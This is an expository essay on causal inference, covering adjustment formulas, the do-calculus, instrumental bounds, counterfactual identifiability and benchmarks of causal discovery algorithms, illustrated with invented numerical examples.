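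We can use the same numbers to evaluate a rule for choosing treatments. If doctors gave open surgery to everyone with large stones and keyhole surgery to everyone else, the success rate would be 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.73, or about 80%. Giving everyone open surgery would raise the success rate by only 3 percentage points and require about twice as many major operations. Bottou therefore considers it sensible to reserve open surgery for the most serious cases.

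These predictions assume that a patient's chance of success depends on their condition and the procedure, and that this dependence stays the same when doctors change how they choose treatments. They also assume that nothing else influences both treatment and success. Bottou suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon might have influenced both, which could reverse the conclusion again. If a coin flip had decided the treatment, no such variable could have influenced it.

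### The same table with a different graph

The more detailed table is not always the right one. *Causal Confirmation Measures* contrasts the kidney stones with an example in which the treatment affects the third variable, blood pressure. Suppose the table came from a trial in which a coin flip assigned each patient to drug A (upper row) or drug B (lower row). The columns now show patients whose blood pressure was normal or high a month later. Drug B brought blood pressure down to normal in 270 of 350 patients, and drug A in 87 of 350.

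In this graph Treatment has no parents, so P(recovery | do(treatment)) equals P(recovery | treatment), and the pooled figures are correct. Drug B is better, with a recovery rate of 83% against 78%. A researcher who compared only patients with the same blood pressure would ignore drug B's main benefit, lowering blood pressure, and recommend the worse drug.

A researcher cannot use a statistical test on the table to decide which column to use, because the numbers are identical in the two cases. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives this as the reason for relying on causal rather than statistical considerations. The approach is older than Pearl's graphs. Irzik and Meyer recommended analysing the paradox with Wright's path analysis in 1987, according to Dong, Cai and Zhao, who also quote the claim by Pearl and two co-authors that causal graphs "fully resolve" the paradox. The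 graphs settle which figures to use once we know the causes, but a doctor who is unsure whether a variable influences the treatment or results from it will still be unsure about the treatment.

### The back-door criterion

Often researchers cannot measure all the parents of X. Pearl's back-door criterion identifies other sets of variables that they can adjust for instead. A set Z meets the criterion for the effect of X on Y if

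1. Z contains no descendant of X; and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

The effect of X on Y is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z).

Pearl calls the paths in condition 2 back-door paths because they enter X from behind. They carry the spurious part of the association between X and Y, while the directed paths out of X carry its effect. Within a group of people with the same value of Z, no spurious association remains, so comparing people with different values of X shows the effect of X on Y. Condition 1 excludes variables like the later blood pressure, which carry part of the effect. It also ensures that the intervention would not change the sizes of the groups, P(z).

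Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. People with more education are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find a good job even if they do not. To see how the criterion handles several variables at once, we can add family background and ability, with arrows taken from one of Pearl's graphs:

- Background → Education and Background → Enrolment
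- Ability → Education and Ability → Job
- Education → Enrolment and Education → Job
- Enrolment → Job

Adjusting for education blocks the path Enrolment ← Education → Job and two others, but it also opens the path Enrolment ← Background → Education ← Ability → Job, on which education is a collider. The researcher must therefore also adjust for background or ability. Either is enough, and background is the obvious choice because ability is hard to measure.

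Pearl concludes that researchers should be cautious about the common practice of adjusting for as many pre-treatment variables as possible, because adjusting for some of them increases the bias. The formula also works only if every group includes people with each value of X. If doctors had never used keyhole surgery on large stones, the data would provide no way to estimate how well it works on them.

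### Adjusting without measuring the common cause

Sometimes no measured variables block the back-door paths, but the effect is still identifiable, meaning that the observed distribution and the graph together determine it. Pearl's example is smoking. Suppose, as some people once argued, that a hidden genotype both makes people crave nicotine and gives them lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, the graph is

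- Genotype → Smoking and Genotype → Cancer
- Smoking → Tar → Cancer

Nobody has measured the genotype, so we cannot adjust for it. But we can work out the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, then combine them.

The only back-door path between smoking and tar is Smoking ← Genotype → Cancer ← Tar. It is blocked at Cancer, which is a collider, so P(tar | do(smoking)) = P(tar | smoking). Between tar and cancer there is an open back-door path, Tar ← Smoking ← Genotype → Cancer, but adjusting for smoking blocks it. Write x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer, and let x′ run over both smokers and non-smokers. Then

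P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′).

Smoking affects cancer only through tar, so we weight these probabilities by how often each amount of tar results from smoking:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′).

This is the front-door formula. To see it at work, suppose that half of the population smokes, that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs, and that a survey finds these rates of cancer (all the numbers are invented, and the rates are much higher than real ones):

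| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 52% | 42% |
| Non-smokers | 28% | 18% |

In the data, 51% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers have cancer, a difference of 32 points. The probability of cancer would be 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.40 if everyone had tar, and 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.30 if nobody did. If everyone smoked, 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 39% would have cancer, compared with 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 31% if nobody smoked. Smoking therefore adds only 8 points, and the genotype accounts for the other 24.

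I generated these figures from a model with a genotype, and the formula recovers the model's true effect without using it.

In that model, half of the population carries the genotype, and 80% of carriers and 20% of other people smoke. The genotype adds 40 percentage points to the risk of cancer, and tar adds 10. Since smoking raises the probability of tar by 80 points, its true effect on the risk of cancer is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points.

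The formula depends on the missing arrows. If smoking also damaged the lungs in some way that did not involve tar, or if working in a polluted city both left tar in people's lungs and gave them cancer by another route, the answer would be wrong. Few real cases meet the conditions as neatly as the example. Still, the result contradicts standard advice. As Pearl notes, most of the literature on experiments warns against adjusting for anything the treatment affects, yet here the effect can be calculated only because somebody measured such a variable.

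### The three rules of the do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus replaces such case-by-case arguments with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. In each rule, X, Y, Z and W can each stand for several variables, and X or W can be empty. The expression P(y | do(x), w) means the probability of y among cases where we observe w after setting X to x.

1. **Ignoring an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
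2. **Exchanging an action for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. **Ignoring an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. However, we keep the arrows into any member of Z that is still an ancestor of a variable in W once the arrows into X have gone.

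Rule 1 holds because a model with a replaced equation is still a causal model, so d-separation still applies. If somebody sets the gas level of the grill by hand, the position of the knob carries no information about the flame. In rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths. If these are blocked, observing Z and setting Z lead to the same prediction for Y, as they do for air pressure and storms. In rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z leaves only the paths that start with an arrow out of Z. If none of them is open, setting Z does not affect Y, just as pushing the barometer's needle does not affect storms.

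The front-door formula takes five steps:

1. By the ordinary laws of probability, P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)).
2. By rule 2, P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), since the only back-door path from smoking to tar is blocked at cancer.
3. By rule 2 again, P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)). Without the arrows into smoking and out of tar, nothing connects tar with cancer.
4. By rule 3, P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)). Without the arrows into smoking and tar, nothing connects smoking with cancer.
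5. P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | do(z), x′) × P(x′ | do(z)). Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y | z, x′), because smoking blocks the back-door path, and rule 3 turns the second into P(x′), because tar does not affect smoking.

Substituting the results into step 1 gives the formula, with no do left on the right-hand side.

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta proved in 2006 that they are, as did Ilya Shpitser and Pearl. If the rules cannot remove every do, then there are two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution but different values for the effect. More data of the same kind could not distinguish them.

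A simpler test is often sufficient. It comes from a theorem that Pearl proved with Jin Tian and gives in *The Mathematics of Causal Relations* (2010). The test first deletes every variable that is not an ancestor of Y. The effect of X on Y is then identifiable if every path between X and each of its children contains an arrow out of a measured variable. Smoking passes because its only child is tar, and the path through the genotype contains the arrow from tar to cancer.

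### When the effect is not identifiable

The simplest graph in which the effect of X on Y can't be worked out from observations has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both. Suppose half of the population takes vitamin pills, and exactly these people stay healthy. The pills may keep them healthy, or the pills may do nothing and a careful way of life may lead people both to take pills and to stay healthy. If everyone took the pills, everyone would be healthy in the first case, but only half would be in the second. Both cases fit the graph and the records, so the graph and the records don't determine the effect of the pills. This would still be true if a little randomness were added to each case.

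One remedy is to find an instrument, a variable that influences X, affects Y only through X, and shares no common cause with Y. In a clinical trial whose participants do not always take the drug they are offered, the random offer is an instrument. Suppose a trial offers a drug to 100 patients and withholds it from 100 others, with these invented results:

| Group | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
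| Offered the drug and took it | 90 | 63 |
| Offered the drug and refused it | 10 | 3 |
| Not offered the drug | 100 | 40 |

Comparing those who took the drug with those who did not would be misleading, because people who refuse a drug may differ in other ways that affect recovery. But the offer was random, and it raised recovery from 40% to 66%.

If the equation for recovery is linear, Y = βX + U, the instrument determines β. The offer Z is independent of U, so the covariance of Z and Y is β times the covariance of Z and X. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives β. When the offer has only two values, this ratio is the difference in recovery divided by the difference in uptake, (0.66 − 0.40) / 0.90, or about 29 percentage points. The completeness theorems do not rule this out, because they concern conclusions that follow from the graph alone, and linearity is an additional assumption.

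Without that assumption, the trial still sets limits on the effect. Suppose all 100 patients in the offered group had taken the drug. Of the 90 who did take it, 63 would still have recovered and 27 would not. Any of the 10 who refused might have recovered, so the recovery rate would have been between 63% and 73%. Without the drug, 40% recover, so the effect lies between 23 and 33 percentage points. A larger trial would estimate these limits more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

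Alexander Balke and Pearl worked out the limits on the effect for the general case in which the offer, the treatment and the outcome each have two values. A patient can respond to the offer in four ways (always taking the drug, never taking it, doing as offered or doing the opposite), and recovery can respond to the drug in four ways, so there are 16 types of patient. Balke and Pearl found the largest and smallest effects that any mixture of these types consistent with the data could produce. According to Pearl, the limits can be close enough together to be informative even when many patients do not comply.

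The data can also show that a supposed instrument is invalid. If recovery varies greatly with the offer among people whose treatment stays the same, either the offer affects recovery directly, perhaps by upsetting patients, or something influences both the offer and recovery.

Researchers can also experiment on a different variable. They cannot set people's cholesterol directly, but they can assign diets at random. Pearl shows that researchers can work out the effect of cholesterol on heart disease from such an experiment if diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, and if cholesterol and heart disease have no hidden common cause. They can relax the second condition if they measure a suitable variable on the causal path from cholesterol to heart disease.

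### Interventions that are hard to define

Another difficulty, which also applies to cholesterol, is that do(X = x) does not specify how X is set. The standard example is obesity. A person can reach a lower weight through exercise, diet, surgery, smoking or a wasting disease, and these have very different effects on the heart, so it is unclear what effect do(weight = 70 kg) has on heart disease.

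Wang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of an assumption called consistency, which requires that a person who has treatment a has the same outcome as they would if somebody had assigned them a. This makes sense only if a refers to one treatment, or to several versions with the same effect. Structural causal models typically assume that an intervention on any variable is well defined, so drawing an arrow from weight to heart disease assumes that an intervention on weight is well defined.

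Suppose half of the slim people in a survey are slim because they exercise, and 5% of this group develop heart disease. The other half are slim because they smoke, and 15% of them develop it. The average rate is 10%, but neither an exercise programme nor a campaign to promote smoking would produce that rate, because it depends on the mix of exercisers and smokers among slim people at the time of the survey.

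A defender of structural models can reply that exercise and smoking should be variables in the graph, with their own arrows to heart disease. An exercise programme is then an intervention on exercise, which changes weight and also strengthens the heart directly. The effect of weight itself is the effect it has when exercise, smoking and everything else that influences both weight and heart disease are held fixed. This effect is well defined if the equation for heart disease stays the same however people reach their weight. But no health service can change weight and nothing else, so estimating the effect of the exercise programme is more useful for policy decisions.

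The effect of a treatment can also depend on how many people receive it. P(y | do(x)) describes a population in which everyone has X = x, and calculating it from individual cases assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Vaccines violate this assumption, since an unvaccinated person is safer among vaccinated neighbours. Kidney operations might violate it too. If every patient had open surgery, the same surgeons would have to perform twice as many of these operations, and the success rate of 83% assumes that they would perform them just as well.

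## What do counterfactuals add that experiments cannot settle?

The do-operator describes what would happen if somebody acted on a population. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had been different, such as whether a patient who died without a drug would have lived if she had taken it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes questions about seeing, doing and imagining, and gives an invented medical example in which the answers differ.

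A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug saves all the resistant patients and kills all the others. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot observe resistance, but they usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Seeing: how many treated and untreated patients survive? | 74% and 32% |
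| Doing: how many would survive if everyone took the drug, or if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining: how many of those who died untreated would have lived with the drug? | 2% |

The drug looks good in a survey because doctors mostly give it to the patients it helps. A trial would show that it does harm on average. The counterfactual shows that the doctors chose well, since the drug would have saved hardly any of the untreated patients who died and would have killed 89% of those who survived.

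### Computing a counterfactual

Write Yₓ for the value that Y would have had in a given case if X had been x. With a complete structural causal model, we can calculate its probability in three steps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains:

1. Use what we know about the case to update the probabilities of the disturbances.
2. Replace the equation for X with X = x.
3. Recompute the other variables from the new equations and the updated disturbances.

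Suppose a storm has come, and we ask whether it would have come if the air pressure had stayed steady. In the barometer model, storms occur on 26% of days: 18% on which the pressure falls and U_S = 0, and 8% on which it stays steady and U_S = 1. Seeing the storm raises the probability that U_S = 1 from 0.1 to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. With the pressure set to steady, a storm comes exactly when U_S = 1, so the probability that the storm would still have come is also about 0.31. If somebody kept the pressure steady on an ordinary day, the probability of a storm would be only 0.1. The counterfactual probability is higher because the storm is evidence about the winds and humidity that day.

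### Two games that no experiment can tell apart

Wang and colleagues give the example of a bet in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Guessing heads rather than tails makes no difference to anyone's chance of winning, but if you had guessed tails this time, you would be $10,000 richer.

Now suppose the players never see the coin. Let X be the guess and U the coin, each 0 for heads and 1 for tails. X and U are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let Y be 1 if the player loses and 0 otherwise. In an honest game, the player loses exactly when X and U differ. In a rigged game, Y = U, so the player loses whenever the coin lands tails, whatever the guess.

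| Guess X | Coin U | Y in the rigged game | Y in the honest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both games, every combination of guess and result has probability 1/4. If somebody dictates the guess, the player still loses half the time, and fixing the result has no effect on the guess. So neither observing X and Y nor experimenting on them can distinguish the games. The games do differ in what would have happened to a player who guessed heads and lost, which means the coin landed tails. Had this player guessed tails, they would have won the honest game but still lost the rigged one. Bareinboim and colleagues use nearly the same pair of models, adapted from Pearl, for a patient who took a treatment and died. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died in one model but would have lived in the other.

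Faithfulness would exclude the honest game, because the guess influences the result but is independent of it. But the problem also arises between faithful models with the same graph. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like Ted, 11% of those exposed and 6% of the others develop it, and we assume that exposure and cancer have no common cause. Perhaps 6% of people would get cancer either way and another 5% only if exposed. Or perhaps nobody would get it either way, 11% would get it only if exposed, and 6% only if *not* exposed. The probability that Ted would have avoided cancer without asbestos is 5/11, or about 0.45, in the first case and 1 in the second. An American civil court requires a probability above 0.5, so it could not decide Ted's claim from these figures.

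If asbestos never protects anybody from cancer, which seems a natural assumption, the figure is exactly 0.45, the least favourable to Ted. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classes a similar assumption, that exercise never causes diabetes, as one that no trial can check. A trial could show that exercise reduces diabetes on average, but not that it gives nobody diabetes.

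### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that this situation is typical. In their terms, counterfactuals "collapse" to interventions in a given model if every model that matches it on all observations and interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals. Interventions collapse to observations if every model that matches it on all observations also matches it on all interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models in which either collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

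Experiments can settle the counterfactuals in some models. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y always equals X, experiments show what Y would have been had X been different. But in a typical model, a small change can alter the counterfactuals without affecting the results of any experiment. In one version of Ted's case, 6% of people get cancer whether or not they are exposed to asbestos, 89% never get it, and 5% get it only if exposed. We can move one percentage point out of each of the first two groups, so that one point gets cancer only if exposed and the other only if not exposed. The cancer rates remain 11% with exposure and 6% without, but the probability that asbestos made the difference for Ted rises from 5/11 to 6/11. The general proof uses the same kind of exchange.

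The theorem shows that no general method can derive counterfactuals from experimental results alone, however many experiments there are. It does not rule out deriving them with further assumptions, and some counterfactuals need very few. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) note in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that when a treatment has only two values, a survey and a trial together are enough to work out how untreated people would have fared with the treatment. In the medical example, 21.5% of all patients take the drug and survive. If everyone took it, 25% would survive. The extra 3.5% of patients must come from the 71% who did not take it, so about 5% of the untreated would have survived with the drug.

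The same data do not determine what share of the untreated patients *who died* would have survived. These patients make up 48.3% of the total, and the 3.5% could all be among them or all among the untreated survivors. The answer is therefore between 0 and 7%, and only the equations give the exact figure of 2%.

Experiments almost never give exact answers to counterfactual questions, but the remaining uncertainty can be small. If 99% of patients recover with a drug and 1% without it, the drug makes the difference between illness and recovery for between 98% and 99% of them, and a doctor would rarely need a more precise figure.

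### The logic of counterfactuals

Although experiments leave counterfactuals open, these still have to be consistent with one another. In 1998 David Galles and Pearl proposed axioms for them. For any fixed values of the disturbances:

- **Effectiveness:** if we set X to x, then X has the value x.
- **Composition:** if W would be w when we set X to x, then setting W to w as well changes nothing. In symbols, Wₓ = w implies Yₓ,w = Yₓ.
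- **Reversibility:** suppose we set X to x. If also setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y instead would make W equal w, then Y equals y when we set neither. In symbols, Yₓ,w = y and Wₓ,y = w imply Yₓ = y.

On the gas grill, composition means that if the gas level is already high, setting it to high doesn't change the flame. Reversibility matters in systems with feedback. If one shop would charge £6 whenever its rival charges £5, and the rival would charge £5 whenever the shop charges £6, then these are the prices they charge when left alone, provided their equations have only one solution. Reversibility requires W and Y to be different variables, because otherwise it would imply that a variable already had whatever value we set it to. Halpern, in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011), says the original papers omitted this condition.

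Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, proved that axioms of this kind, together with some basic rules of logic, are complete. For acyclic models he adds an axiom that excludes loops of influence, and every statement in his formal language that holds in all acyclic models then follows from the axioms. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, point out that reversibility follows from the other axioms in acyclic models.

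In the richer language that the philosopher Rachael Briggs developed in 2012, we cannot always infer B from "A" and "if A had been the case, B would have been". Suppose the grill's flame is high and the meat is well done. If somebody had set the flame to high by hand, turning the gas down to medium would have left the meat well done, because the flame would no longer have depended on the gas. The flame is in fact high, but it does not follow that turning down the gas would have left the meat well done.

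The axioms do not help the player who lost the bet. Both games satisfy them, so logic cannot settle what experiments leave open.

### Effects that run through a mediator

Some counterfactuals contain others. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes an automatic camera system that issues speeding tickets. A car's colour might affect the chance of a ticket in two ways. Other road users may react differently to a red car and so change its speed, and the system may be biased against red cars. Speed is a mediator, a variable through which colour influences tickets.

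To isolate the effect that runs only by way of speed, imagine that a car stays blue but goes as fast as it would have gone if it were red. Let M record whether the car speeds and Y whether the driver gets a ticket. The indirect effect is

P(Y_blue,M_red = 1) − P(Y_blue = 1).

M_red is the speed the car would have had if it were red. Y_blue,M_red is a nested counterfactual because it sets M to a value that is itself counterfactual. Setting every car to the same speed would not give this effect, since colour may change the speed of some cars but not others.

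Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of drivers would speed in a blue car and 50% in a red one, and that the system tickets 80% of speeding blue cars and no other blue cars. If all the cars were blue, 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of drivers would get a ticket. The nested counterfactual is the share who would get a ticket if all the cars were blue but everyone drove as they would in a red car. To calculate it, we need the probability that a driver both would speed in a red car and would get a ticket for speeding in a blue one. If these two events are independent, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, and the indirect effect is 40 − 24 = 16 percentage points. Bareinboim and colleagues show that we can always rewrite nested counterfactuals in this way, as joint probabilities of simpler ones.

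This independence connects two hypothetical worlds, one in which the car is red and one in which it is blue. In a structural causal model with independent disturbances it holds automatically, because one event depends only on the disturbance for speed and the other only on the disturbance for tickets. But the usual experiments cannot test it. Suppose that the drivers fall into these groups:

| When the driver would speed | Share of drivers | Chance of a ticket if made to speed in a blue car |
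|---|---|---|
| In a car of either colour | 30% | 80% |
| Only in a red car | 20% | 100% |
| In neither | 50% | 72% |

The average chance is still 80%, and so is the chance for those who speed in a blue car of their own accord. If nothing changes for red cars, every experiment that sets colour, speed or both has the same results as before. Yet the nested probability is now 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 44%, and the indirect effect is 20 points instead of 16.

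### Are claims about other worlds testable?

Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that nobody can observe counterfactuals or test assumptions about them empirically. Thomas Richardson and James Robins object in particular to assuming independences between different hypothetical worlds. With Linbo Wang, they write that even a randomised trial cannot recover how a person's outcomes under different treatments depend on each other. The three also describe two ways to avoid such assumptions. One is Dawid's approach, which uses only conditional independences among decisions, observations and consequences. The other is to use Single World Intervention Graphs, which show the potential outcomes of an intervention with fewer assumptions than a structural model.

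Anyone who only wants to predict interventions loses little by following these critics. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves derive the do-calculus without counterfactuals. But a court cannot use the critics' approaches to determine whether asbestos made the difference for Ted, and the critics object that no data could settle that question.

Raghavan and Bareinboim reply that experiments can measure some counterfactuals. Auditors could give drivers red cars, then edit the footage so that the camera system receives pictures of blue ones. The drivers would go as fast as they do in red cars, but the system would treat the cars as blue. The share of drivers ticketed would directly measure the nested probability, and so distinguish 40% from 44%. A critic can answer that this is an ordinary intervention on a further variable, the colour in the footage. It measures the original counterfactual only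 if colour affects the system solely through the pictures. That is plausible for a camera, but few drugs can be separated cleanly into a part that causes a side effect and a part that acts on the disease.

Experimenters can also record which treatment a doctor would have chosen and then assign one at random. They can then directly measure how the drug works out for patients the doctor would have left untreated. The experiment still cannot show whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug, because that patient would have to go through the illness twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that each case can pass through each causal process only once, which implies that no experiment can sample the same person's outcomes both with and without a treatment.

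*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that this physical limit also limits what researchers can infer. If a counterfactual is beyond the reach of such experiments, no causal graph lets researchers calculate it exactly without assumptions about the form of the equations, though the new data can narrow the bounds. The objection therefore still holds for Ted, while for indirect effects it depends on which experiments are feasible.

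Another reply is that what we can test depends on what we measure. Someone who sees the coin can tell the honest game from the rigged one after a few rounds. Similarly, a better understanding of how asbestos causes cancer might reveal which group Ted belongs to. But if cancer develops partly by pure chance, no further measurement would settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on David Lewis's account, it would then be false that Ted would have escaped cancer without asbestos. At most, it would be true that his *chance* of cancer would have been 6%.

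*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) accepts that many counterfactual assumptions are unfalsifiable and gives a method for separating them from the testable part of a model. Analysts can then change the counterfactual assumption without changing any of the model's predictions about interventions. An expert witness could tell the court that the cancer rates of 11% and 6% come from data, while the 45% figure also depends on assuming that asbestos never protects anyone.

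## How often do these methods give the right answer when the truth is known?

Causal conclusions from observational data depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully test. But researchers can check a method's conclusions by applying it to a system whose causes they already know. They can see whether a discovery algorithm such as PC recovers a known graph, or whether an effect calculated by adjustment matches the result of a randomised experiment.

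### A network of proteins

Immune cells pass on signals through chains of molecules that activate one another. By 2005, biologists had spent about two decades working out the connections. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data* (2005), Sachs, Perez and colleagues measured 11 of these molecules in thousands of individual human cells. They treated some cells with reagents that activate or inhibit a particular molecule. Then they searched for simple graphs that fitted the data well, and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of 500 high-scoring graphs.

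The result had 17 arrows. Fifteen of them matched well-established connections, although one of the 15 pointed the wrong way. The other two were less familiar, but earlier papers had reported them in rat heart cells and colon cancer cells. The algorithm missed three well-established connections. One of the less familiar arrows ran from the protein Erk to the protein Akt, so the researchers tested it with a new experiment. As the graph predicted, suppressing one form of Erk reduced the activity of Akt but did not change that of a third protein, PKA.

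The success depended heavily on the interventions. From 1,200 cells without them, the same method found only ten links and could not tell the direction of any. *Reproducing the causal signalling network in Sachs et al., Science (2005)*, a re-analysis by the makers of the bnlearn software, shows how much the assumed form of the equations also matters. An algorithm that assumed linear relationships and normal distributions found eight links, all of them correct, but gave a direction to only two, both backwards. The measurements are strongly skewed, and some of the relationships are curved. After bnlearn sorted the measurements into low, average and high, a different algorithm found nine of the 17 links and one false one, but still had almost no evidence about direction. It recovered all 17 arrows, along with eight extra ones, only when the scoring took account of which molecule the experimenters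 had manipulated. Even this result looks better than it should, because the reference graph left out the three connections that the original study had missed.

### Is the reference graph right?

In the textbook network, the protein Raf activates Mek, which activates Erk. Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, point out that a reagent inhibiting Mek also changes the level of Raf. Either Mek also influences Raf, which an acyclic graph cannot represent alongside Raf's effect on Mek, or the reagent acts on more than Mek. They also found no dependence between Mek and Erk. If the textbook is right about these two proteins, the data violate faithfulness.

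The interventions are another difficulty. Most of the reagents change how strongly a molecule acts on others, not how much of it there is, so do(X = x) does not describe them. This may be why *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning* found that adding the intervention data did not make its predictions more accurate. Mooij and Heskes also found that 848 measurements of Raf and Mek were identical in two supposedly different experiments.

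When they searched for the acyclic graph that best explained the data, the graph they found looked less like the textbook network than the 2005 graph did. Yet it explained the data best, followed by the 2005 graph and then the textbook network. The comparison is not quite fair to the textbook network, since the researchers had fitted the other two graphs to these measurements. But it means that an algorithm scored against the textbook network can get a lower score for describing the data well.

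An algorithm can also score lower for finding a real connection that the reference graph omits. *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model* (2018) added three links to the 2005 graph, two of which belong to a fuller version of the known network. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020) notes that the measured molecules may also have hidden common causes. According to *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021), the reference graph itself often varies by one or two arrows between studies. A difference of one or two arrows between algorithms on these data therefore means little.

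### Which of two variables is the cause?

It is much easier to be sure of the truth for a single pair of variables. For example, altitude affects the temperature at a weather station, but not the reverse. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, collected 100 such pairs from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. The task for an algorithm was to identify the cause in each pair, assuming no hidden common cause, feedback or selection bias. The researchers gave less weight to pairs from the same data set, because pairing a shellfish's age with each of four measures of its weight does not give four independent tests.

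The original version of Hoyer's additive-noise approach, which selects the direction that leaves a disturbance independent of the cause, was one of the best methods overall. It was right 63% of the time, with a margin of error of 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. A variant reached 69%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Mooij and colleagues had tried 37 methods, so some would have done well by luck. They estimated that they would have needed about 120 independent data sets, more than three times as many as they had, to show that an accuracy of 65% was better than guessing. A rival family of methods had been around 80% accurate on an earlier, smaller version of the collection, but was now only somewhat better than chance. Adding a little noise to the data could remove even that advantage.

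### How simulated data can reveal the answer

Since trustworthy reference graphs are scarce, most researchers test their algorithms on data from equations they have written themselves. They then know the true graph, but the equations may make it too easy to find. Take a chain in which each variable is the previous one plus a new disturbance of variance 1:

- X₁ = ε₁
- X₂ = X₁ + ε₂
- X₃ = X₂ + ε₃

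Suppose a simulated chain X → Y → Z starts with a variance of 1, and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows that variance tends to increase along the causal order in many commonly simulated systems. A simple method based on this pattern matched the strong performance of some much more sophisticated algorithms. Rescaling all the variables to the same variance left those algorithms unable to find the true graph, or even one that was Markov equivalent to it.

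In real data, a variable's variance often depends on its units. Recording people's income in pence instead of pounds multiplies its variance by 10,000, which would move income towards the end of the supposed causal order. Rescaling prevents this, but Reisach and colleagues found that the same systems also leave a pattern in the covariances that an algorithm could exploit, so not every rescaled simulation is a fair test.

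### A broader comparison

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems, of which 1,000 are random and 200 imitate something real. In one of the 200, wildfire smoke triggers an official alert, and how much smoke people inhale depends on the amount in the air, how they react to the alert and how leaky their houses are. Another uses meteorologists' formula for converting a barometer reading to pressure at sea level.

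The main score, F1, combines the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows that it finds. If the true graph has 20 arrows and a method draws 30, of which 10 are correct, the two shares are 1/3 and 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. The table gives average scores for some of the methods, each given 1,000 observations from every system.

| Method | Random systems | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
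|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained neural network) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained neural network) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES (search for the best-scoring graph) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM (linear equations, non-normal disturbances) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Regression with the variables in random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

PC hardly beats the last row, a control, but its advantage is larger if we count mistakes instead. On the random systems, PC made an average of 115 errors per graph and the control made 218, because the control draws far too many arrows.

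Developers train the pretrained networks on large collections of systems, mostly simulated, whose graphs they know. A high score may therefore partly reflect how closely the test resembles the training systems. On 13 real data sets, including the protein measurements, FoundCause's score fell to 0.21. The best score was 0.39, from another pretrained network, CDFM. TabCausal reached 0.46 on the seven data sets that include interventions. The reference graphs for these data come from experts or experiments, and Li and colleagues warn that nobody has independently verified them, so some answers counted as errors may be correct.

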